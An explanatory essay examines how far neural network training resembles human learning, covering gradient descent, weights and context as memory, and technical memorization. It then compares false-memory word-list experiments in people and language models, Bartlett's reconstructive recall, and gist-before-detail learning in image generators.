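# How far neural network training resembles human learning

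## What the analogy claims and the terms it needs

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. An untrained network produces noise, but its output improves as it works through examples, so people describe the process in human terms, saying that the network learns, reads, remembers and forgets. People use these terms more for language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, than for most other networks, because language models train largely on text that people wrote for other people to read.

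People also use the comparison when arguing about what AI companies should be allowed to do. OpenAI's public help page, *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, likens the model to a teacher who has studied widely and can explain ideas without reciting the original texts. Sag's *The Fallacy of Compression* quotes the opposite slogan from the writer Alex Reisner, that large language models "don't 'learn'—they copy". Sag answers that the slogan relies on the idea of compression, which is accurate in the computer scientist's sense of the word but misleads anyone who thinks of an MP3 or a JPEG.

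### Three claims in one phrase

"It learns like a person" can mean that the process is alike, so that training changes something in the network much as study changes something in a brain. Researchers have to look inside the network and the brain to check this. It can also mean that the behaviour is alike, so that a person and a model make the same mistakes on the same test and forget the same things. Researchers can check this by running the same test on both. Or it can mean that the two deserve the same judgement, so that a company may do with a training set whatever a reader may do with a library book. That claim also needs a moral or legal premise, which experiments cannot supply.

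Learners that share a learning process should not always be judged alike. *The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026), a philosopher's paper on what AI suggests about human learning, cites evidence that dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Suppose a dog and a six-year-old have both learned from reward that the low shelf in a bakery holds biscuits, and each takes one. We would talk to the child about other people's property, but we would ask the dog's owner to pay. Blame depends on whether the learner can understand that the biscuit belongs to somebody, and we can't determine that from a shared dopamine signal.

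Nor does like behaviour establish a like process. A pupil and a pocket calculator both give 56 for seven times eight.

### How training works

Training a language model means repeating one short loop an enormous number of times. The example used here, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", comes from OpenAI's page.

1. Software splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and predicts as single units.
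2. The model takes in the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Early in training these probabilities are close to random.
3. The program compares them with the token that really came next and computes an error, the loss. A standard formula is L = −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If "right" got a probability of 0.10, the loss is about 2.30; if it had got 1, the loss would be zero.
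4. For each weight *w*, the program works out how a small change would affect the loss, and nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it: new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. After the nudge "right" might get 0.12, for a loss of about 2.12.

Researchers call this procedure gradient descent. Backpropagation computes all the weight adjustments at once by passing the error backwards through the network's layers. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the next token is the correct answer. Each sentence slightly shifts a great many weights, and these shifts are mixed in with those from every other sentence.

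Together, those shifts can let a network perform correctly on cases outside its training data, which is called generalization. McClelland and Botvinick's *Deep Learning*, a chapter on what such networks imply for the study of human memory, describes a small network that trains on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. After five passes through the set, it names about 98% of new digits correctly. The network stores everything it needs to generalize in its weights and a few similar numbers.

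Developers run the loop in stages. Pretraining is the first and longest, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Some later training, called reinforcement learning, replaces the correct next token with a score for how good the output was. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed. The user's words enter the context, which is the text the model can currently consult, and the model uses it to predict its reply one token at a time. Rothschild warns against confusing the slow adjustment of weights with the fast, flexible use of context that it makes possible.

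### Kinds of human memory

Psychologists also divide human memory into types, which do not match these stages neatly. Working memory briefly holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021) points out that most people can keep seven random digits in mind by repeating them, but not fourteen. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as yesterday's lunch. Semantic memory is knowledge of facts and word meanings, which a person can have without recalling when they learned it.

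Brain damage can impair memory for events (episodic memory) while sparing general knowledge (semantic memory), as it did in the patient known as HM. To treat his epilepsy, surgeons removed both of his medial temporal lobes, the region around the hippocampus. Afterwards he could not recall a memory test minutes after taking it, yet his reading, vocabulary, general knowledge and IQ were intact. Through constant repetition over the following years, he even learned that John F. Kennedy had become president and been assassinated. McClelland and Botvinick read such cases as support for a theory of two learning systems, a fast one in the hippocampus and a slow one in the neocortex that changes its connections a little at a time, as a deep network does. They also report that newer work treats episodic and semantic memory as closely intertwined, and that neuroscientists still debate whether the brain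 does anything like backpropagation.

Another distinction, between wording and meaning, matters most for comparisons with language models. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, a person who takes in a sentence forms two memories of it in parallel, a verbatim trace of the exact words and a gist trace of their meaning. The verbatim trace fades faster. In an example from *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (Rosendaul, Su and Ceci, 2023), someone who drank a Coke at lunch and still has the verbatim trace can reject the suggestion that it was a Sprite, while someone who has only the gist, "a cold, fizzy drink", may accept it.

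Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, argues from several kinds of experiment that people form gist separately from their memory of the wording, not from what remains of it after the details fade. The word "doctor", shown too briefly for anyone to notice it, still speeds up people's response to "nurse", so people take in some meaning without the wording. Nonsense syllables leave a memory of their form without any meaning. In tests soon after study, whether people recognize a sentence they saw does not predict whether they will also "recognize" a paraphrase they never saw. After a week the two are positively correlated, because people then judge both by gist. If the experimenters strengthen the verbatim trace, by repeating the sentences and testing at once, the correlation becomes negative, because people use the wording they remember to reject the paraphrase.

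The older rival theory, reconstructive memory, holds that a person rebuilds an event from a partial trace and general knowledge. Reyna objects that it describes some errors well but does not predict when people will rebuild an event and when they will report it exactly. Her own theory has difficulty with some findings. Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023), in *Representation of shared surface information and false memory*, found signs of gist retrieval when people falsely recognized abstract shapes, which have no meaning to extract. They note that Brainerd's group has since considered a third, contextual trace. Much of the evidence for and against her theory comes from experiments in which people remember words that were never on the list they were given.

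The training loop does not set up separate stores for wording and meaning, so the same weights have to carry both for whatever a model retains. If a model makes a gist-like error, its behaviour resembles a person's, but showing that the underlying process is also similar would require separate evidence from inside the network.

### Weights, context and their proposed counterparts

The usual mapping, found in the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025), matches weights with long-term memory and context with working memory. It draws on the standard view in biology, described in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023), that brains keep long-term memories in the lasting strength of synapses and working memory in the current activity of neurons. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), the AI company Anthropic defines the context as the model's working memory.

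| Part of the system | Proposed human counterpart | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Long-term knowledge, especially semantic memory | Widely accepted as a rough match; how far the brain's learning rule resembles backpropagation is in dispute |
| Context | Working memory | Disputed, because the context lacks the small capacity typical of working memory |
| Context | Episodic memory | A rival proposal, from similar patterns of retrieval |
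| Stores outside the weights | The hippocampus | A partial inspiration for engineers, and a loose match |

A model's context differs from human working memory in capacity. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to fifty people and nine models. People recalled 6.88 digits in a row on average, while every model was perfect on lists of up to twenty. The models came close to a perfect score on all ten tasks, and telling them to imitate a person with a limited memory mostly failed to bring them down to a human level. It worked better to impose a limit like the one people have naturally, by making the model compress what it read into four short notes and answer only from those. Four is a common estimate of how many chunks a person can hold in mind. Even then, the model's pattern of forgetting did not always resemble a person's.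 Contexts do have limits of their own, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* cites tests in which models make poor use of much of their advertised context length.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, propose a different counterpart, episodic memory. They study induction heads, components that search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If "cat" followed "light" earlier, the next "light" makes "cat" more likely. Similarly, when people recall a list of words in any order, one word tends to bring up its neighbours on the list, and more often the word after it than the word before. Ji-An and colleagues found the same lopsided pattern in the attention of induction heads in GPT-2, an early language model. They also showed that an influential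 mathematical model of human episodic recall has nearly the same structure as one type of induction head. This likeness is more detailed than a shared label, but it holds between one component and one theory of recall. A person can also remember an episode for decades, while the context is lost when the session ends unless another program saves it.

How well a model uses text in its context doesn't show what its weights store. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, notes that what is in the context does not automatically become long-term memory. If a user pastes in a chapter of a novel and the model quotes it back, the quotation is no evidence that the weights contain the chapter, any more than a student's quoting from an open book shows that she knows it by heart. Conversely, a model that fails to produce a passage from its weights may handle it easily once somebody supplies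 the text.

### Memorization as a technical term

In machine learning, memorization concerns only a model's weights. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorized a piece of training data when a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece can be reconstructed from the model. They distinguish this from extraction, in which a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy, and from regurgitation, in which the model produces one regardless of the user's intent. Memorization happens during training, and the output only reveals it, so a chatbot with a filter that blocks long quotations may have memorized a text that it never shows to users. Much of what a model learns is not memorization by this definition, because the model also generalizes across many texts without keeping a recoverable copy of each.

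The word "memorization" causes confusion. In the legal article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) call it an unfortunate choice because it sounds like a student preparing for an exam, which researchers never meant. The computer scientist Carlini puts "memorized" in scare quotes even while insisting that GPT-2 reproduces text from its training data word for word. A student who memorizes a page has usually set out to do so and can report having done it, but the technical term implies neither intention nor awareness.

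### When an analogy supports a conclusion

An argument by analogy starts from two things that are alike in known respects, adds that one of them has a further feature, and concludes that the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a reason not to judge such arguments by counting likenesses. "Has the same colour as", for swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", for lines. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of the same length do.

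In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed listing the features of the two things being compared in columns, with likenesses running horizontally between the columns and connections between features running vertically within each. Thomas Reid had argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. To assess this argument by Hesse's method, we would check whether orbiting and turning have anything to do with life on Earth. Hesse required the vertical connection to be causal and ruled out any analogy in which the two things differ in an essential property. Both conditions are a little too strict. Good analogies in mathematics involve no causes. Benjamin Franklin noted a dozen properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and inferred that metal points would attract lightning too, though no known cause linked those properties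 to the attraction. Paul Bartha's 2010 version requires a clear connection of any suitable kind between the known likenesses and the inferred feature, and no critical difference that would break the connection in the new case.

English negligence law has a good example. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The consumer could not have inspected the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its faults. Although a lift resembles a crane far more than it resembles a bottle of ginger beer, liability depended on the chance to inspect and not on the other resemblances.

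An analogy between people and models supports a conclusion only if they share the feature that the conclusion depends on. The philosopher John Norton objects that no general scheme can certify analogies, because whether each one holds depends on particular facts about the case. That is a fair objection to applying this test mechanically, and it is why the comparison with human learning needs checking case by case.

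If the teacher in OpenAI's analogy does not recite her sources, one good reason is that she has forgotten their exact wording but remembers the gist. The conclusion depends on this forgetting, not on her years of study or her skill at explaining. The comparison assumes that a model's weights lose exact wording in the same way, but that has to be measured. Reisner's slogan also has a gap, since proof that a model memorized some passages would not show that everything it does is copying.

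Rothschild is more careful. He grants that AI systems train on vastly more data than any person encounters, use algorithms with no known counterpart in biology, and fail in ways that people do not. He then asks which features human learning "would need to share for the analogy to be informative". He concludes only that a single kind of gradual, error-correcting learning could serve for language, vision and games. For that, the brain needs some way to make predictions that later experience can correct, but it does not need backpropagation or a trillion words of text.

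Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that supervised learning, which is learning from examples labelled with the right answer, happens in nature at all, and points out that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild concedes that nature provides no labelled examples but replies that an animal may generate its own, because each moment of experience shows whether its last prediction was right. He cites the dopamine findings and the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and he calls this evidence suggestive, which seems about right. The difference in how much data models and humans learn from does little to weaken his argument, but it would defeat an argument that used the amount of text a model needs to estimate how much language a child has to hear.

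## Word lists: false memories in people and in models

The standard way to give people a false memory in a laboratory is to read them a list of related words. One of the best-known lists is: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy. All fifteen words are associated with "sleep", which is not on the list. Afterwards the experimenter asks people to write down the words they remember (a recall test), or presents single words and asks whether each was on the list (a recognition test). Many people remember "sleep" being on the list. Psychologists call such a word the critical lure, and they call the procedure the Deese-Roediger-McDermott experiment, after James Deese, who described the effect in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, who revived it in 1995.

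In one of the 1995 experiments, people wrote down the lure for about 55% of the lists. On recognition tests they accepted it 72% to 84% of the time, depending on the conditions, which is about as often as they accepted words they had heard. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. The most effective lists produced the error in 60% or more of people, while others produced it far less often.

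Fuzzy-trace theory explains these false memories by proposing that people store separate traces of a list's wording and its meaning. Fifteen words about going to bed leave a strong memory of their general meaning, and "sleep" fits that meaning as well as any word on the list. Only a memory of the exact words can show that "sleep" was absent, and after fifteen words that memory is weak. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* tested whether people who could not recognize the listed words would still "remember" related ones, by showing some lists at 20 milliseconds a word. People falsely recognized related words at every speed.

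The theory also predicts that people will make fewer errors if they can hold on to the wording. Abadie and Rousselle (2023), in *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults*, review experiments in which people kept a short list in mind for a few seconds. People who could silently repeat the words falsely recognized 11.5% of related words on average. When a second task prevented rehearsal, the figure rose to 31%. Abadie and Rousselle's own experiment used eight-word lists on themes such as the forest, followed by about eight seconds of responding to digits. Adults falsely recognized 47% of related words and children 42%. Preventing rehearsal made no significant difference in this experiment, perhaps because the experimenters announced the theme before each list, which made the gist very strong.

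Some of these false memories include details. A person may report hearing the lure and even remember that it was second on the list, which psychologists call phantom recollection. Abadie and Rousselle estimate that phantom recollection accounted for half of the adults' errors but only 16% of the children's. They argue that children get better at connecting words by meaning as they grow up, which makes them more prone to this mistake.

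### The same lists in a model's context

A language model usually takes the test under much easier conditions than a person does. The experimenter puts the list and the questions into one conversation, so the exact words are still in the context when the model answers, as if a person could look at the printed list during the test.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, compared how well models remember with how well they control their responses. A 2025 version included 168 questions about twelve word lists, and the larger models did not make the human error of accepting the lures. De Langis and colleagues also found signs that models have trouble inhibiting automatic responses, so it seems unlikely that unusual self-control explains this result. More probably, having the list available was enough for the models to reject the lures.

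Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, report a false-memory effect in one model but not in two others. They gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, 120 words from eight lists and then asked about single words, either immediately or after some arithmetic. GPT-4.1 accepted every word that had been on the lists, 5.3% of the words that had not, and 11.4% of the lures, which they call highly consistent with the human effect. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, two smaller models that anyone can download, rejected every lure.

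The two studies' descriptions differ more than their numbers. GPT-4.1 accepted lures about twice as often as other unlisted words, and people also accept lures more often. But eight lists have only eight lures, so a gap of six percentage points comes to about half a word per test. People accept lures almost as readily as words they have heard, whereas GPT-4.1 accepted all of the listed words and roughly one lure in nine. Neither study found an effect as large as the human one in a capable model, so "human-like" is a generous description of what Cao and colleagues found.

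GPT-4.1 made a much larger error in another of their experiments, which used no related words at all. It read 980 pairs, each of which put an invented object in an invented location, and then had to tell these pairs from new combinations of the same objects and locations. Some objects and locations appeared in a single pair, others in as many as twenty. Cao and colleagues measured the model's evidence that it had seen a pair *q* as

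a(*q*) = log [P(old) / P(new)],

where P(old) and P(new) are the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible answers. A score above zero counts as a yes. For pairs the model had really read, the average score stayed well above zero throughout. For new combinations it climbed from about −4.7, when each part had appeared once, to zero, when each had appeared twenty times. GPT-4.1's false acceptances rose accordingly, from 16.9% to 52.5%. They also became more common as the test went on and the context grew longer.

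A list in the context doesn't protect a model from every false memory. People err in the same direction. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Ross, false acceptances rose from 9% to 22% as the number of pairs sharing a part went from one to four. According to one theory of human recognition, familiarity is the sum of a test item's matches with everything a person has studied, so a new combination of often-repeated parts seems familiar. Cao and colleagues note that their results fit this theory better than a rival theory in which extra associations weaken the memory of the real pairs. They also warn that memory theories with incompatible assumptions can predict the same behaviour.

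### Where "sleep" lies among the vectors

A model can reject "sleep" and still represent it as close in meaning to everything on the list. To study this, researchers use embedding models, neural networks that turn a text into a vector, which is a long row of numbers. Training arranges these vectors so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

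cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|),

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that "sleep" was (4, 3), "dream" was (3, 4) and "bread" was (−3, 4). The similarity of "sleep" and "dream" would be (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and that of "sleep" and "bread" would be (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) put all 24 of the published lists through an embedding model with 1,024-dimensional vectors. "Sleep" fell inside the cluster of words from its own list, and unrelated words fell well outside. The researchers then built a simple recognition memory that accepted any word whose similarity to the list exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.82, just high enough to reject every unrelated word, it accepted 14 of the 24 lures (58.3%). Barman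 and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about 55% and conclude that biological and artificial memories fail for the same reason.

The match between the two percentages is weaker than it looks. In the 1995 experiments, people wrote down the lure about 55% of the time when recalling the lists. But the program simulates a recognition test, and on that kind of test people accepted the lure 72% to 84% of the time. The threshold is also a convention, as Barman and colleagues acknowledge, and a stricter or looser one would have given a different rate.

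Their more general argument does not depend on that match. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, prove that a memory of this type cannot get rid of such errors by adjusting its threshold. Suppose that the vector for "sleep" is a weighted average of the vectors for the listed words, **c** = Σ *aᵢ***x***ᵢ*, where the weights *aᵢ* are never negative and add up to 1. If a word's score is the dot product of its vector with some fixed vector, then the score of "sleep" is the same weighted average of the listed words' scores:

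s(**c**) = Σ *aᵢ* s(**x***ᵢ*).

An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so if the score for "sleep" were exactly an average of the listed words' scores, any threshold that accepted every listed word would also accept "sleep". In practice its score is only close to such an average, so the proof works only if every listed word clears the threshold by more than the difference. This helps to explain why the program rejected ten lures, since on those lists at least one listed word must have fallen below the threshold or only just cleared it.

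*The Price of Meaning* also compares several kinds of memory on the lists. A vector store, which files texts by their vectors and retrieves the nearest, again accepted 58.3% of lures, though at a threshold of 0.864. A graph memory, which links similar texts into a network, accepted 20.8%, but it used a different embedding model. Keyword search accepted none, but it ignores meaning. Its results agreed with a search by meaning only 15.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, also rejected every lure when the list was in its context. Barman and colleagues report that its internal vectors nonetheless failed to separate the lures from the listed words.

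| Who or what took the test | What was available at the test | Lures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| People, in the 1995 recognition tests | Their own memory | 72–84% |
| GPT-4.1 (Cao and colleagues) | The full list in context | 11.4% |
| Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B (Cao and colleagues) | The full list in context | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Barman and colleagues) | The full list in context | 0% |
| Vector store (Barman and colleagues) | Vectors only | 58.3% |
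| Graph memory (Barman and colleagues) | Vectors and links between them | 20.8% |

Barman and colleagues say that Qwen can reject the lure because it has the literal sequence of tokens, a record separate from its vectors. People can reason too, but they have no such record, so when they try to check where a memory came from, they have to rely on the same representations that caused the confusion. This fits the experiments in which silent repetition reduced the error, since repeating the words keeps something like an exact record for a few seconds. Barman and colleagues also suggest that Qwen reasoned its way to the answer, but this is less clear because they recorded only its first "yes" or "no". Components like induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of the current token, might be enough without reasoning.

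The position of "sleep" among the vectors also does not show that human false memory works by cosine similarity. Psychologists built the list from words that people associate with "sleep", and embedding models learn from text by people who use those words together, so a model that had learned English well could hardly place "sleep" far from them. This is a real likeness between what people and models have learned about words, but grouping related words is not enough to produce false memories, since a thesaurus also groups "sleep" with "doze", "nap" and "slumber". The model's mistake came from the researchers' program, which accepted every word above a similarity threshold.

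A theory of the human mechanism would also have to explain phantom recollection and the lower error rate in children. A more direct test is to compare lists. If closeness of vectors explains the error, the lists whose lures lie closest to their words should produce the most errors in people. A match on one average rate, with one embedding model, is much weaker evidence.

### When the model loses the list

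If a language model avoids false memories because it has an exact record, removing that record should make its memory more like a person's. The ten-task comparison by Wang and colleagues, in which models remembered far more than people, included a test of this kind. In one task, word recognition, words appeared one at a time and the participant judged whether each had appeared before. The task ended at the third error.

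Wang and colleagues compared the distribution of people's scores with the distribution of scores from a model's repeated attempts. They rescaled the scores on each task to a common range, measured the area between the two cumulative distributions and subtracted it from 1, so identical distributions would have a likeness of 1. Telling a model to imitate a person with a limited memory sometimes lowered its likeness to people. GPT-5.4's fell by 0.13 on a task about who lives in which city. The instructions helped many models only when the task was to retell a story. Examples of real participants' answers helped GPT-5.4 if they came from the same task, but examples from another memory task did not. The model was apparently copying the surface form of particular mistakes rather than applying a general idea of limited memory.

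Restricting the model to four short notes of its own worked better. On the digit task, this raised the likeness of the small model Qwen3-8B by 0.61. Word recognition also improved across models, by up to 0.26. On questions about a factual passage, the effect varied, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed none.

Even then, the models' mistakes differed from people's. When people got a string of digits wrong, their answer was the right length 55% of the time. Models instructed to imitate a limited memory got the length right in 87% of their wrong answers, because they often reproduced the whole string with a digit or two changed in the middle. Models working from notes tended to stop early. After one wrong digit, they got the next one wrong 94.1% of the time, compared with 71.2% for people.

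An obvious next experiment is to give the "sleep" list to a model that is allowed to keep only four notes. If one note read "words to do with going to bed", the model would have the gist of the list but not its exact words, so it would have little basis for rejecting "sleep".

The evidence so far supports the view that people and models represent meaning in similar ways, but not that they recall a short list in similar ways when the model still has the list in its context. Many AI products don't keep everything in the context, and instead summarize old conversations or file them in a vector store. Barman and colleagues, who declare a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs, expect vector stores to return close matches for things that nobody put in them. Adding keyword search or a direct check of the original text can reduce these errors. Someone who asks an assistant whether a client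 mentioned an allergy last month should therefore find out whether the assistant is using the transcript or only a summary.

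## One picture: general content is learned before exact detail

The theory that people rebuild their memories goes back to an experiment that the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported in *Remembering* (1932). He had people read a Native American folktale, "The War of the Ghosts", and retell it later. They did not know the culture it came from, and they changed the details that made no sense to them. Bartlett concluded that remembering is "an imaginative reconstruction, or construction" and is hardly ever exact (passage reproduced on the web page *What I remember*).

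Bartlett had printed sample retellings but no overall figures, and for decades nobody could repeat his result. Several partial replications failed before Bergman and Roediger (1999) followed his procedure closely in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*. They tested people 15 minutes and one week after the people had studied the story, and tested everyone they could still reach after six months. People forgot more over time, and a growing share of what they did recall was distorted. At the long delays they also added new material.

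Exact wording disappears much sooner than six months. Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, played the story twice to 114 Harvard students and asked them 12 hours later to write it down in the same words. Of the 42 short statements into which the researchers divided the story, students wrote between 26 and 29 on average, but only two or three were word for word or nearly so. In typical changes, the two young men went fishing instead of seal hunting, or the warriors had guns instead of bows and arrows. A night's sleep made students more accurate than a day awake, but it also led them to include more events that the story only implied. Practising recall soon after hearing the story had the same two effects.

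*Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett himself reported some impressively detailed and accurate recall, so his experiments don't show that memory is always unreliable. Wagoner, in *The Constructive Mind*, complains that psychologists now take "reconstructive" to mean "distorted", whereas Bartlett was describing how people use the past to meet the needs of the present. The amount of loss also depends on the procedure. Bartlett sometimes had one person retell a story repeatedly and sometimes passed it along a chain of people. *Bartlett revisited* compares the two methods using word lists, and finds that recall of the words held steady when the same person repeated them but fell markedly along a chain.

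### Memory as compression

Changes like these make sense if memory is a form of compression. What a learner already expects before meeting a new item is called a prior, and a good prior saves storage. If the prior gives an item the probability *p*, an efficient code needs about

−log₂(*p*) bits

to specify it, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. This is the loss from the training of language models, −ln *p*, in different units.

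Suppose a student hears that two young men went down to a river. She thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that they went to fish and a 1 in 256 chance that they went to hunt seals. Storing "they fished" would take 2 bits, and storing "they hunted seals" would take 8. For a listener whose neighbours hunt seals, the two numbers might be reversed.

These are the amounts of memory needed to store each item exactly. A memory without room for 8 bits could store "they went to the river to get food" and fill in the rest at recall. The student would then probably say that they went fishing, which is the change Denis and colleagues describe.

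If this account is right, the expectations that distort a strange story should help people retain one that fits them. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026), in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, had people retell a story on five consecutive days and measured how much the events and their order changed. A new story with the plot of Cinderella changed less than either a scrambled version of itself or an equally coherent story with an unfamiliar plot.

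### Two models that store a gist and some surprises

Spens and Burgess (2024), in *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, implemented this idea in a program, drawing on the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the neocortex learns slowly. The fast part is a network that stores a scene after a single exposure. When given random noise, it outputs stored scenes, which models how the brain replays memories during rest. The slow part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It trains on the replayed scenes.

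In the fuller version of the program, the fast store keeps only the few numbers that serve as the gist and any parts of the scene that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. Spens and Burgess give the example of someone who sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. The forest is predictable, so a concept is enough to store it, but storing the animal requires sensory detail. At recall, the autoencoder produces a typical scene and the program pastes the stored details over it. If the researchers raise the error threshold for storing a detail, the memory takes up less space and recall becomes more stereotyped.

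The program made several mistakes that people also make. It recalled handwritten digits as more typical than they were. It recalled a wider view of scenes that were unusually close up and a closer view of scenes that were unusually far away. People's memories of pictures seem to shift in the same way, though psychologists dispute the details. When Spens and Burgess stored a blurred shape with the concept "cube", the program recalled a cube, and when they stored it with "sphere", it recalled a sphere. People who draw an ambiguous sketch from memory similarly make it look like what the experimenter led them to expect. The program also falsely recalled many of the words missing from the false-memory lists, and did so more often when the lists were longer, as people do.

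*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) extends the approach to stories, using the language model Mistral 7B to represent the neocortex.

1. A small network compresses the story into a single vector, which takes up only one token of Mistral's context.
2. The program measures how badly Mistral predicts each phrase of the story when it has only this vector to go on.
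3. The fast store keeps the vector and the worst-predicted phrases.
4. At recall, Mistral receives the vector, the stored phrases and the story's first line, and writes out what happened.

One of the 500 test stories is about Jane, who oversleeps on the first day of a new job and arrives an hour late. Working from the vector alone, Mistral wrote that Jane overslept, then had trouble finding the office and got lost. Getting lost is not in the original story.

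Spens and Burgess then fine-tuned Mistral on its own reconstructions, so that it could recall the stories without the fast store. Before this training, Mistral's answer to why Jane was late was a guess about traffic. Afterwards, it answered that she overslept. The stories it recalled from the fast store were less concrete, detailed and specific than the originals, and those it recalled after fine-tuning were even less so. People's written accounts of events in their own lives changed in the same direction when they described the events again months later. Mistral also tended to complete stories that stopped too early and to drop material after a natural ending, as people do when they remember videos.

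Spens and Burgess trained copies of Mistral on Wikipedia articles about different subjects, then trained each copy on the tale "The War of the Ghosts". The copy trained on health articles added a doctor who bandaged a man's wound. The copy trained on sport articles had the men play football, and the team from the hero's village won.

The errors resemble human ones, but so would those of almost any system that compresses a story and rebuilds it from expectations. The simulations show that such a system can produce human-like distortions, not that the brain uses one. Spens and Burgess say they are not arguing that language models mirror the brain, and they add that Mistral forgot old stories faster than people would.

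The model is also in some tension with Bartlett's experiment, because its fast store prioritizes surprising details, but those are the details Bartlett's readers changed. Spens and Burgess left these details out when they simulated the compression of his story, to make the results easier to interpret. They suggest that people may be most likely to forget moderately surprising details, which are neither strange enough to store nor familiar enough to predict, but they have not simulated this.

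### Training eight vectors on one image

In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) followed a single memory as it formed in Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It can then make a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step, normally guided by a caption.

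Saglietti and colleagues left the caption empty and froze the model's weights. They added eight vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which enter the network through a pathway alongside the one for captions. They trained only those 8,192 numbers, using one target image. At each step, the program added noise to the target, used the network to try to remove it, and adjusted the vectors to reduce the error. The training included no label or description of the image.

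At intervals during training, the researchers generated pictures from different random noise. The first pictures were unrelated to the training image. When the training image was a portrait, the pictures soon showed other people in the same style, and then the person in the portrait with varying poses, clothes and lighting. By step 2,500, the model produced the training image whatever noise it started from.

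To measure the two kinds of learning, the researchers converted every picture into two vectors. One came from DINOv2, a network that gives similar vectors to pictures with similar content. The other came from Stable Diffusion's own image encoder and kept much closer to the surface appearance. For each kind of vector, they calculated

bias² = |**m** − **t**|² / |**t**|²,

where **m** is the average vector of the generated pictures and **t** is the vector of the target. They then found the step at which this distance had completed half of its total fall. For the median image, surface appearance reached its halfway point 21.4 times later than content did. If content got halfway at step 50, for example, surface appearance would get there at about step 1,070.

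That figure comes from thirty images of animals, vehicles and faces that Stable Diffusion had generated, so they suited its prior unusually well. For eighty real photographs, the ratio was 10.6. The order was the same when the researchers used other measures of content and surface, and they saw a similar progression in another image generator and in a video generator. In the video generator, the direction a car was moving became fixed early, while the look of the scene still varied.

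Memories large enough to hold an exact copy still learned the general content first, so a shortage of space does not explain why exact detail came later. A memory with only one vector learned the general content on about the same schedule but never reached an exact copy.

### Why broad features might come first

Saglietti and colleagues propose an explanation that treats an image as a list of yes-or-no features. Some are broad, such as "contains a face", and others are very specific, such as "has a hand in exactly this position". Training gives each feature a push of strength *u*, which multiplies the odds of that feature by e^*u*. If a feature currently appears in a fraction *p* of the generated pictures, a small push changes that fraction at a rate of

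*p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose that 30% of the pictures contain a face and one in a thousand has the hand in the right place. The rate for the face is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. For the hand it is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001, which is about 210 times smaller. A push of *u* = 1 would raise the share of pictures with a face from 30% to 54%, but the share with the hand in place only from 0.1% to 0.27%. The face also needs less storage, since it takes 1.7 bits to specify and the hand takes about 10. Broad features also tend to occur together, so a push on one can make others more common.

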